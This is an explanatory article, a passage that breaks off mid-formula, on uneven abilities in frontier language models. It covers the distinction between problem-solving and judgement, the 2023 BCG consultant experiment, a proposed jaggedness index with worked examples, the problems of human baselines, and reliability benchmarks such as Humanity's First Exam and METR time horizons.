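# Uneven abilities in frontier language models: strong problem-solving, weaker judgement

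## What jagged capability means and what counts as judgement

Jagged capability, or jaggedness, means that an AI model's abilities are uneven across tasks when compared with people's. Someone who can solve olympiad mathematics problems can nearly always tell which of two decimal numbers is larger, and a programmer who can rewrite a large system usually has some idea of which systems need rewriting. A language model can have the first skill in each pair without the second. By late 2026 the strongest models match or beat experts on many tasks that have a stated goal and a checkable result, such as proving a given theorem or making a given program run faster. They tend to do less well at what people usually call judgement, which includes deciding which goal deserves the effort, which of two workable designs to prefer, and whether there is a problem that nobody has mentioned.

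Researchers still disagree about how large the gap is between models' problem-solving and their judgement, and whether one weakness or several cause it. This matters for how much AI can speed up research, since much of research is choosing what to do next.

### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable weights, which developers first train to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. "Frontier model" is a loose name for the most capable models at a given date, so the models it covers change every few months. An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. It runs a command, reads the result and issues the next command, and it may continue for hours before a person looks at the outcome.

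After the text-prediction stage, people compare several answers to the same request, and developers train the model towards the answers people preferred. For mathematics and code, a program can mark the work, which costs less than human comparison. Willison (2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI developer, describing training on "automatically verifiable rewards" as the major new stage of 2025. A verifiable reward is a mark that a program can give, such as for a passed test or a correct final answer. The model attempts a problem, the program marks the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights so that successful kinds of attempt become more likely. Many people suspect that this method explains much of the pattern of uneven abilities in today's models.

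A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items meant to measure one ability. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay on the limits of language models, gives two examples: GSM-8K, a set of more than eight thousand school-level word problems, and FrontierMath, whose problems range from undergraduate to research level. The essay also gives reasons to treat benchmark scores with caution. A model may have seen the test items in training. GPT-4, for example, did very well on programming questions published before its 2021 training cutoff and much worse on later ones. An accuracy score also doesn't show whether slightly rewording the questions would have changed the model's answers.

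A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people, with which researchers compare a model. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, singles out two obvious groups, a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts. The baseline also depends on the scoring and the working conditions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that PhD-level specialists scored 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised themselves. It also describes a 2025 study in which 21 physicians averaged 20% on 304 unusually hard diagnostic cases. Those physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or consult colleagues, so outscoring them does not show that a model would outscore doctors working under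 normal conditions.

### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed a similar unevenness in computers. They could reach adult standard on intelligence tests or at draughts fairly easily, but the perception and movement of a one-year-old child were difficult or impossible to reproduce. The common explanation for this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, is that recognising a face feels effortless because evolution has refined the ability over millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. If so, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine.

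In *On Jaggedness*, Coey doubts that evolution explains why present models are uneven. Face recognition, language and social understanding were presumably useful to our ancestors, and AI has steadily caught up on them. Coey adds that a feel for promising research directions may have the same evolutionary origin, and asks why it should be any different. This counts against treating judgement as permanently human. It is a weaker basis for predicting that AI will acquire research taste, because face recognition had a great many examples labelled with the right answer and research taste mostly lacks them.

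With language models, the unevenness appeared within intellectual work. Morris and colleagues recall that GPT-3, in 2020, handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2023) that a journal published in 2026, introduced the word "jagged". It describes an irregular frontier running through a professional's workload. Two tasks that look equally difficult may fall on opposite sides of it, so that help from AI improves the work on the task inside the frontier but worsens the work on the one outside. The researchers added this framing late, as it does not appear in the plan they registered before their experiment.

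On 25 July 2024, Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" on X to describe how leading models could solve complex mathematical problems but still fail at some very simple ones. As an example, he gave a leading model's wrong answer, just before, to the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy acknowledged that the phrase might have come from there. In *Phrase*, a note for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) concludes that the paper probably inspired the coinage.

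The two expressions differ slightly in meaning. The "frontier" of 2023 separates tasks on which people do better with AI from tasks on which they do worse. Karpathy's phrase describes the model alone, as do most later uses. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, spoke in 2025 of "artificial jagged intelligence", and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how coding agents speed up the company's research, is subtitled "The jagged frontier".

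Morris and colleagues explicitly define jaggedness by comparison with people. Humans are uneven too, so a model whose strengths and weaknesses matched theirs would count as smooth, however uneven its raw scores. They also propose a jaggedness index to measure the spread. In practice, a jagged profile makes it harder to infer one ability from another. In people, according to the Yale Review essay, one skill often predicts similar skills. An employer who learns that an applicant has won a programming contest can reasonably assume a good deal else about the applicant, but the same result from a model supports far fewer assumptions.

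### The consultant experiment of 2023

The experiment behind the phrase involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, or about 7% of its consultants in individual-contributor roles. Senior BCG staff designed the tasks to resemble the firm's daily work. Each consultant first did a comparable task without AI to measure their ordinary skill. The researchers then assigned them randomly to one of three conditions: no AI, access to GPT-4 (then the most capable model available), or GPT-4 plus short training materials on prompting it.

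In one arm of the experiment, 385 consultants worked on inventing a shoe for a neglected market. The task had 18 subtasks, including listing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had tested these beforehand to make sure GPT-4 handled them well. Three graders marked each answer out of ten. The average was 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4 and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the training. Consultants with AI also completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked about 25% faster.

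The other 373 consultants received a business case of the kind BCG uses in job interviews. They had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet of financial data and a file of interviews with insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant, and GPT-4 reached a wrong conclusion when given the instructions and all the material. The right brand was recommended by 84.5% of consultants without AI, 70.6% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those with GPT-4 and training. On average, the two AI groups scored 19 percentage points lower than the group without AI. Consultants with AI took roughly 26 to 31 minutes, compared with 38 for those without it. Graders who did not know the correct brand found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, including the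 wrong ones.

The task on which AI did harm was a business recommendation drawn from mixed evidence, but the study's design is too limited to treat the result as an early measurement of weak judgement. The researchers chose the case because GPT-4 failed on it, and they had only one such case, which they name as a limitation. They measured consultants working with a model, so part of the harm comes from people trusting it too much. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

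There is no correct list of ten shoe ideas, and no program can mark an inspiring memo to staff, yet GPT-4 raised marks on the shoe tasks by about 30%. So the lack of an answer key cannot by itself put a task beyond a model. The brand case, by contrast, required the solver to notice that two sources conflicted and decide which deserved more weight. Dell'Acqua and colleagues relate their result to a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and others, in which AI brought larger gains in creating content than in making decisions. Margondai and colleagues caution that most of those experiments predate frontier language models and that many used much simpler systems.

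### Four features of judgement

Judgement is choosing what to do, or which option is better, when no given test settles the matter. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, offer a sharper version from economics. In the standard theory a decision maker chooses an action x while the world is in some unknown state θ, and receives a payoff u(x, θ). A signal s, such as a forecast, narrows down the state. The best action is then the one that maximises the expected payoff,

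∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s),

where F(θ | s) is the probability distribution over states once the signal has arrived. Textbooks take the payoff function u as known. Agrawal and colleagues suppose that someone has to work it out, at a cost in time and effort, and they reserve the word judgement for that work. Finding out about θ is prediction.

One example is a bank that must approve or refuse a credit card payment. Software can estimate the chance of fraud, but if that chance is 10%, the bank still needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying for a theft. The fraud estimate doesn't include that comparison. Similarly, a radiology scan may give a two-thirds chance that a mass is benign, but whether to operate depends on how much each mistake would harm the patient.

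Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model that only humans can supply judgement. That was a reasonable simplification in 2019, when AI mostly meant software that classified and forecast things, but it is not evidence about what a language model can do. Their definition is also narrower than ordinary use in engineering and research, where decisions that people call judgement tend to have four features. The goal is not fully given, and no automatic check exists. Feedback is slow, or so noisy that people learn little from one outcome. The criteria also conflict, so an option that is better on one is worse on another.

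A problem-solving task has a given goal and a result that can be checked. For example, a programmer might be told to "make this query run in under 50 ms" because a request to a database takes too long. This may be very hard to do, but a timer can show within seconds whether the new query is fast enough. Any rewrite that returns the same data in 49 milliseconds has succeeded.

The instruction "Decide whether to speed up the query or add a cache" concerns the same slow request. A cache keeps copies of recent answers so the database doesn't have to compute them again. It is often quick to add and handles heavy traffic well, but users will sometimes see old data, and the team will have another component that can break. Speeding up the query keeps the data fresh, but it may take a week and may slow down other operations. The instruction doesn't specify how much stale data users will tolerate,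 how fast traffic will grow or who will maintain the result. A poor choice may show up a year later as a string of odd bugs, and nobody can rerun the year with the other design. Engineers call this a technical tradeoff, a choice between workable designs that each do better on a different criterion.

### Three kinds of judgement

Choosing between technical options, as with the cache, is the easiest kind of judgement to study. The options are few and already known, and experienced engineers can at least say which they would prefer and why.

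Judging which research ideas are worth pursuing is more open-ended than engineering. This judgement is called research taste, and it covers the choice of both questions and approaches. There are many candidate ideas, and most will fail. Even a good idea can fail for reasons unrelated to its quality, and nobody finds out what the unpursued ideas would have yielded. Feedback is therefore much worse.

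Judgement includes noticing things nobody asked about, before there are any options to choose between. An engineer sent to speed up a query might find that the web page using it has had no visitors for months. Nobody asked whether the query was still needed, so the engineer helps by raising that question. The same ability lets an engineer notice when a request is missing a fact it needs to make sense.

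The distinction between noticing and choosing has some theoretical support. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) separates "opportunity judgment", the ability to recognise that one could start or improve something, from "payoff judgment", the ability to know which action to take in a given situation. In its model, tools that take over implementation always complement opportunity judgement, meaning the two are worth more together, but only some of these tools complement payoff judgement. This result concerns the economic value of skills and does not show that language models lack either one. It does suggest that a single score for "judgement" could hide which kind was lacking. The BCG brand case had this problem, since a consultant could fail it by overlooking the clue in the interviews or by seeing it and giving it too little weight.

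### Failures that resemble weak judgement

Unreliability is the failing most easily confused with weak judgement. A model that completes a task on half its attempts can do the task, but not dependably. Evaluators often report a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Toby Ord in which the horizon at 80% success was only about a quarter as long as at 50%. They also describe Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simple simulated business over a long period. Every model in the original 2025 test had some runs that went off course and never recovered, and results varied widely from run to run. Repeating the same question helps to tell the two failings apart, because an unreliable model gives scattered answers, whereas a model with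 weak judgement should make much the same poor choice most of the time.

A model may also give bad advice because it lacks a fact, as when it recommends the cache because nobody told it that the data change every second. If the advice improves once someone supplies the fact, the problem was missing information. Comparisons with human engineers can be unfair for this reason, since the engineers may have worked at the company for years and know its history. A fair test has to give the model the same background. Doing so is part of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing time to bring out what a model can do in a test. But a good engineer who lacked the fact would probably have asked how often the data change, so a model that doesn't ask has failed to notice that it needs to know.

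Jaggedness became famous through slips on easy questions, most of which have little to do with judgement. Whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, for example, has one correct answer, which any calculator will confirm. The Yale Review essay describes another kind of slip, found when researchers at Apple inserted irrelevant remarks into school arithmetic problems. In one, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and the problem mentions that five of Sunday's were rather small. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. All the models in the 2025 tests did substantially worse with such additions. These problems somewhat resemble the brand case, since both require separating what matters from what does not, but the arithmetic has a known goal and an answer that can be checked immediately.

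Overconfidence is harder to classify as a problem of skill or of judgement. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models reported 80–100% confidence regardless of how often they were right. Researchers can measure this as they would a skill, by checking stated confidence against results. But it also affects judgement, because deciding whether to go ahead, look further or ask someone depends on knowing how likely one is to be wrong.

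### Hard cases

A sacrifice in chess lacks most of the features of judgement, although commentators praise it in the language of taste. The player gives up a piece for an attack without being able to calculate whether it will succeed, so material and position conflict in the short run. But both matter only as means to winning, which the rules define exactly. In the terms of Agrawal and colleagues, the payoff is known and the difficulty is all in prediction. A computer can also play millions of games and learn from the result of each. Chess programs overtook people at sacrifices long ago.

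The chess case also shows that the features differ between the player and the trainer. A player at the board must decide immediately with no check available, while whoever trains a chess program has a perfect check at the end of every game. The trainer's position is the relevant one for asking what a model can learn.

Choosing a lemma is harder to classify. A lemma is an intermediate statement that a mathematician proves on the way to a theorem, and a good choice can make a hopeless proof manageable. Proof-checking software such as Lean can confirm that a lemma is true and that the finished proof is valid, but not that a lemma will be useful before it is tried. Choosing one is therefore a decision with delayed feedback and no direct test, within a task whose goal is completely fixed. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, calls such theorems the best possible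 case for agents, because the statement of the theorem is already a rigorous specification that mathematicians have examined for decades. If models now prove hard theorems, they must be choosing at least some lemmas well. A check at the end of a long task can apparently improve the choices made along the way, but it does not help with choosing which theorem to prove.

A design choice can also turn from a judgement into a problem-solving task once the team agrees on what the design must achieve. Suppose the team with the slow query agrees that 95% of requests must finish within 50 milliseconds, that no user may see data more than ten seconds old and that running costs may not rise. An agent can then build both designs, test them under realistic load and report which one meets the conditions. The team exercised judgement when it set those conditions, for example by choosing a limit of ten seconds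 rather than sixty.

Kruer, who is openly sceptical about language models, argues that this earlier step, writing a rigorous specification, can take more labour than building the thing from an informal description. Kruer's example is processor design, where anecdotally about three engineers work on specification and validation for each one who designs. Specifications also change during the work, as the people building a system discover what they should have asked for. Processors are an extreme case because mistakes in silicon are so costly, and most software teams get by with much less of both. But changing specifications are familiar in software too, so one cannot always finish the judging before handing over the solving.

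Research taste divides in a similar way. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a forecasting model for AI progress, splits it into transfer and validity. Transfer is the share of a gain in a small experiment that survives when researchers repeat the work at full scale. Researchers get feedback on transfer by running the large version. Validity is how well the measured quantity tracks what people wanted from the research, and feedback on it is limited and easy to game. In the model, AI's taste for transfer improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and its taste for validity improves by half a standard deviation. Both rates are assumptions, and another forecaster might choose quite different ones. The split itself seems sound, although people usually treat research taste as a single talent.

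The difference between problem-solving and judgement is therefore one of degree. A task becomes more like problem-solving as people specify the goal, find a way to check the answer or shorten the wait for results, so tasks that counted as judgement a few years ago may not count now. To score judgement, researchers need a planted correct answer, as in the BCG brand case, or agreement among experts, or a record of how things turned out. Each of these makes the task easier to check than the decisions it stands for, so researchers test the least checkable decisions last, if at all.

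## How unevenness is measured

A score of 13 out of 15 in a mathematics competition is not directly comparable with 41% on a set of visual puzzles, because one test may be harder than the other. Measuring how uneven a model is therefore requires a common scale. Researchers usually compare the model with people. Some instead rate how demanding each question is, and others look at how often a model gets questions wrong that nearly everybody can answer.

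### The jaggedness index

The index that Morris and colleagues proposed in January 2026 uses human performance as its scale. An evaluator first chooses whether a model's profile will cover cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory; practical skills, such as coding and writing; or deployed impacts, meaning the work people use the model for. Psychologists have already sorted cognitive abilities into ten to twenty broad categories, which is a manageable number, but a model that scores well on memory may still do poorly at real work that requires it. Practical skills mean more to users, but a European Commission catalogue lists about 14,000 of them. Usage data show which tasks matter economically, but only after people have started using the model for them.

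How a profile divides abilities into bars partly determines whether it shows judgement. If coding has a single bar, a model that writes excellent code but picks poor designs will score fairly high, and the profile will hide its poor design choices.

The next step is to choose the people. Figures for average adults are easier to find, while a comparison with experts is more useful for skills with economic or safety consequences, such as finding security holes in software. The evaluator then converts the model's score on each task i into

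z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)),

where xᵢ is the model's score, μᵢ is the human average and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the human scores, a measure of how far individuals typically are from that average. The fraction is an ordinary z-score. It gives the model's distance above or below the average person in standard deviations. The rest of the formula clips it, so that anything above C counts as C and anything below −C counts as −C. Morris and colleagues use C = 3 as their example. Without clipping, a single task on which computers are vastly better than people would swamp everything else.

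The clipped scores together form the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is their standard deviation:

J = √( (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ),

where N is the number of tasks and z̄′ is the mean of the clipped scores. J can be anything from 0 to C. A model that is one standard deviation worse than people at every task has a J of 0, and so does a model that is one standard deviation better at every task. The index measures only the spread, so the mean has to be reported beside it for anyone to know how capable the model is.

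### A worked example

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tests. AIME is a 15-question mathematics competition for American school students who did well in an earlier round. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 13.20 on AIME. The human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation was 3.5, so the model's z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so its z-score is −1.02. If human scores follow a bell curve, the model was in roughly the top 3% of competitors at mathematics and the bottom 16% of people at the puzzles. With two tasks, J is half the difference between the z-scores, or 1.50.

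Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25 and 75%, which give z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47. The mean z-score rises from 0.49 to 1.38, and J falls to 0.91. By this measure, the later model was both more capable and more even, mainly because it had caught up on the puzzles.

Morris and colleagues offer these figures only as an illustration and leave the measurement of real models to later research. Both models are also old, since Google's flagship in November 2026 belonged to the Gemini 4 series. But the example is simple enough to show how the index changes with its inputs.

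### How the inputs change the index

The human average on the puzzles comes from *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how people solve them, and is based on people having three attempts. The average was 60.2% with two attempts and 47.8% with one. If an evaluator used the one-attempt average and kept the same spread, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score on the puzzles would rise from −1.02 to −0.30, and its J would fall from 1.50 to 1.14.

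The two baselines also come from different groups, since AIME competitors are among the best young mathematicians in the United States and the puzzle solvers were a general sample. Average adults would get very few AIME questions right. If they averaged one correct answer, with a standard deviation of two, both Gemini models would be far above the ceiling of 3 in mathematics, and both would look more jagged than they do in the published example.

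Adding a task can distort the result more, enough to reverse the trend. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes a test of visual tasks such as counting the loops in a tangle. The best of six frontier models solved 10.6% of the items, while three people each solved between 94.1% and 97.6%. Suppose both Gemini models would have done about as badly, so that each gets a clipped score of −3 on this third task. J would then be 2.05 for the earlier model and 2.19 for the later one, so the later model, which had seemed smoother, would now seem slightly more jagged.

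| Inputs | J, Gemini 2.5 Pro | J, Gemini 3 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published example | 1.50 | 0.91 | −0.60 |
| One-attempt human average on the puzzles | 1.14 | 0.55 | −0.60 |
| Average adults as the mathematics baseline (assumed scores) | 2.01 | 1.26 | −0.75 |
| A third task with both models at −3 (assumed scores) | 2.05 | 2.19 | +0.14 |

(The last column uses unrounded figures.)

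The index J depends on the mix of tasks, even when no single task is extreme. For a model with a z-score of 2 on every problem-solving task and −1 on every judgement task, J is 3√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of tasks that test judgement. That is 1.5 when half the tasks test judgement, 0.9 when one in ten does and 0.3 when one in a hundred does. Checkable tasks, which mostly test problem-solving, are much easier to collect, so a typical test suite would probably give a low J to a model with a serious weakness in judgement. J would also be the same for a model with the opposite profile, good at judgement and poor at solving problems, so the separate z-scores are more useful for comparing the two abilities.

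Clipping hides differences above the ceiling. A model that scores four standard deviations above the human mean on one task and forty above on another gets a 3 for both. Once a model passes the ceiling on every task, J is 0 however uneven the model is. Morris and colleagues accept that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance, which correspond to z-scores of 2.3 and 3.1. With a ceiling of 2.3, Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics score would already have been within about 0.01 of the ceiling. Evaluators can detect this problem by checking the mean, because if J is 0 and the mean equals C, every score has reached the ceiling.

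Tests that are too easy produce the opposite error. A perfect score counts as 2.50 on AIME but only 1.57 on the puzzles, and these are the highest values a model can get. A model that answered every question correctly on both tests would therefore have a J of 0.47, and no further improvement could reduce it.

Users may also see a different profile of abilities from the one the benchmarks show. The index compares a model without tools to people without tools, but most people now use models that can search the web and run code. Morris and colleagues suggest separately measuring the unevenness users experience, which they call "perceived" jaggedness. A large difference between the two measures could mean that users struggle to write good prompts, or that the benchmark's tasks differ from their own.

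### Human baselines for judgement

The average and spread of human scores are recorded for school competitions, but usually not for judgement tasks. To obtain them, a researcher would have to give the same decision, with the same background, to a fair number of qualified people and score their choices. In ordinary work, one team makes a decision, such as whether to add a cache, only once. A researcher could invent a case instead, but would then have to pay dozens of experienced engineers to learn an unfamiliar system.

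When a task has no right answer, researchers often score a model by how often it agrees with experts, so the experts supply both the answer key and the baseline. If individual experts' scores vary widely, their standard deviation (σ) is large, and dividing by it moves even a poor model's z-score towards 0. A weakness in judgement could therefore disappear from the model's profile because the decisions were hard enough for experts to disagree about them.

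Human baselines can rest on very few people, even where every question has a right answer. The visual exam with the tangled loops had three human participants, whose scores were so close together that a model scoring 90% would get the same clipped −3 as a model scoring 10%. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions on everyday reasoning, reports a human score of 83.7% from nine people. Claude Fable scored 81.9%, and with nine people a gap of under two points means little. The SimpleBench team used to say that the human score beat every model tested, including Claude Fable, but has since struck out the claim.

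"Human level" also depends on which humans take the test, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues. Many baselines come from people who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students or the researchers' own collaborators. The paper proposes rating each question by the share p of the world's population that could answer it, with difficulty L = −log_B(p). If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has difficulty 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer has difficulty 2.

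Nobody has tested the world's population, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to extrapolate its results from those of a group that did take the test, given what is known about the group's age, schooling and so on. They check the method by predicting results they already have, and report low errors for the best version. On the resulting scales, current models are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. The method could fix many of the baselines for schoolwork and reasoning tests. It wouldn't help much with technical tradeoffs or research taste, because hardly any group has scored answers to extrapolate from.

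### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, measure a model's abilities without using the human average. They rate each question from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more on 18 dimensions, using a rubric they wrote for each, and then work out the model's abilities from the questions it can answer. Eleven dimensions are cognitive capabilities, such as logical reasoning, and five are branches of knowledge. The other two are unusualness and sheer volume, which can make a question harder without calling for more skill.

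In a well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 on the rubric for understanding other minds and 0 on the one for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers compared its ratings with human ones.

To profile a new model, an evaluator runs it on the rated questions and plots, for each dimension, how its success rate falls as the demand rises. Each curve yields one ability level, on the same scale as the demands, and these levels make up the ability profile. In a four-dimensional example from Zhou and colleagues, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) will probably fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The question needs level 4 on the second dimension, where the model has only level 2, and the model's strength on the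 third dimension doesn't help. An evaluator can't make this kind of prediction from an average score. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, got 79.8% on AIME questions, but that figure alone doesn't show whether it will solve a particular question, easy or hard.

The volume rating accounts for a common way of making tests harder, which is to add more work to each item. An item with ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, is much harder than an item with one, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. Without this rating, an evaluator might conclude that a model was bad at arithmetic when its small chance of error on each addition had accumulated over the ten.

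Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models in this way. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that reason step by step before answering were stronger in quantitative and logical reasoning, in learning and abstraction, and, to the researchers' surprise, in understanding other people. The reasoning models of that time were systems such as OpenAI's o1, so the profiles are out of date. The method is less dated, because its scales have no upper limit and a model's profile doesn't depend on which other models were tested. It also predicted success on unfamiliar tasks better than statistical predictors without interpretable scales did.

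The approach removes one obstacle to studying judgement, because it doesn't require a human mean or spread, but it still requires knowing whether each answer was right. None of the 18 scales directly covers choosing between workable options. Metacognition, roughly the monitoring of one's own thinking and knowledge, probably comes closest. Somebody could add a rubric for judgement, but they would still need questions whose answers a marker could score.

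### Scores for human cognitive domains

Many published profiles give a model a score for each domain of human cognition. Morris and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Hendrycks and others as an example of defining general intelligence this way. The domains usually come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. Because the list is short and long-established, it is harder for a developer to pick only the flattering categories, and a reader can take in the whole profile at once.

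The list's weakness is that psychologists developed it to describe differences between people. Morris and colleagues warn that it may draw attention to human-like abilities and away from skills that only machines have. The list may also omit an ability that matters in machines, because people seldom lack that ability and so differ little in it.

In the supplement to the 2026 *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues point out that many charts labelled "capabilities" show only the percentage of correct answers in each benchmark or subject. A model with 80% for reasoning and 60% for memory may be better at reasoning, or the memory questions may have been harder. Telling which requires accounting for the difficulty of the questions, through rubrics or human scores.

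### Humanity's First Exam

An average can also hide how dependable a model is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure a model's floor, meaning what it gets right every time. The exam, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, has 544 easy questions. In one, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them.

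Kelly and colleagues drew up a list of 23 elementary abilities from widely shared social media posts about silly mistakes by AI. They then wrote new questions, each testing only one ability. Each question had to be simple to explain, easy for someone without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models, tested in May and June 2026, also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The finished exam covers 20 of the 23 abilities.

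Each original exam question is grouped with three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic, making a family of four. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports 79 families with images and 57 with text alone. The models answered without web search or code. Under the strictest score, a model must answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four attempts, for sixteen correct answers in all.

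On a single try, the best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly, and they solved every family when allowed four tries, but they averaged only 85.8% on the strict sixteen-answer standard. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict standard. Also on the strict standard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

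Some drop in score is inevitable when all sixteen answers in a family must be right. With a single-try score of 97.8%, Astra would have got all sixteen right in only about 70% of families if its errors had fallen at random. It did so in 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families. This concentration also affects how reliable agents are on long tasks. Rojas notes that small error rates compound over a long task, and at 97% accuracy per step, more than half of all 23-step tasks would go wrong if errors were independent. When errors are concentrated, a task that avoids the error-prone kind of step is less likely to fail than this calculation predicts, and a task full of such steps is more likely to fail.

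Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, including 31% from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% from miscounting objects. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less on pictures than on text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern in 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks. It attributed 53% of them to perception, 41% to missing something the picture only implied, and 5% to faulty logic. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, which again suggests shared weaknesses more than random errors.

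The First Exam included a question only if at least one model got it wrong, so its scores don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. According to Faisal, at least three out of four human raters got each original question right, but on a single attempt the raters averaged 90.8%, which is lower than the best models. That average can't be compared with the sixteen-answer scores, which require repeated attempts. Jaggedness compares models with people, so a model's low floor counts as jagged only if people would have done better under the same rule.

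Models are also inconsistent on text. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on several wordings of the same questions. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the median accuracy on the original wording was 93.8%. The median share of problems that a model got right in every wording was 77.8%, and the median share it got right in at least one was 97.8%. Of the problems it failed in the original wording, the median model got 64% right in at least one other wording. Some failures on an ordinary benchmark therefore depend on the wording, as do a larger number of successes.

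### Why a low floor is different from weak judgement

Each question in the First Exam has one correct answer, which a marker can check in seconds. The leading models can find it, but not consistently. One fairly easy remedy is to ask the same question five times and take the most common answer, which works whenever the model is right more often than not. Voting does little for weak judgement, which tends to produce the same poor choice on every attempt.

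The two can also vary independently. A model could answer all 544 questions correctly every time and still spend a week speeding up a web page that nobody visits. Another might sometimes miscount coffee mugs in a photograph but still give good advice on database design, which rarely requires that kind of counting.

A perception error can look like weak judgement. An agent that misreads a graph of server load may recommend the wrong design even if its reasoning is sound. A researcher can check for this by supplying the graph's data as text.

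Of the five areas from which Kelly and colleagues started, false-premise questions come closest to testing judgement. To answer one well, a model has to detect a false assumption in the question without being asked to check for one. But the question's writer planted that assumption, and so knows exactly what the model should detect.

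## Where models match or beat experts

The best evidence that models can match experts comes from tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days and that a program can mark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises performance on such tasks as a time horizon. Mathematicians and engineers have also used models for work that isn't part of any benchmark.

### How METR computes a time horizon

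METR first finds out how long each task takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the original set of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take seconds. Inferring from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to achieve about a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

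The professionals METR timed had about five years' experience on average and the same tools as the agents. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person doesn't distort it. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half.

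In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, METR researcher David Rein explains why the group measures how long tasks take people. Benchmarks usually get harder by requiring knowledge that fewer people have, but models could already answer olympiad questions while failing at errands such as booking a flight. METR wanted to set expertise aside and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objects that timing only people who can do a task hides some of its difficulty. Someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may take no longer to do it than someone multiplying 67 by 34 by hand. Two tasks that take people the same time can therefore make very different demands on a model.

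Each model attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h / t))),

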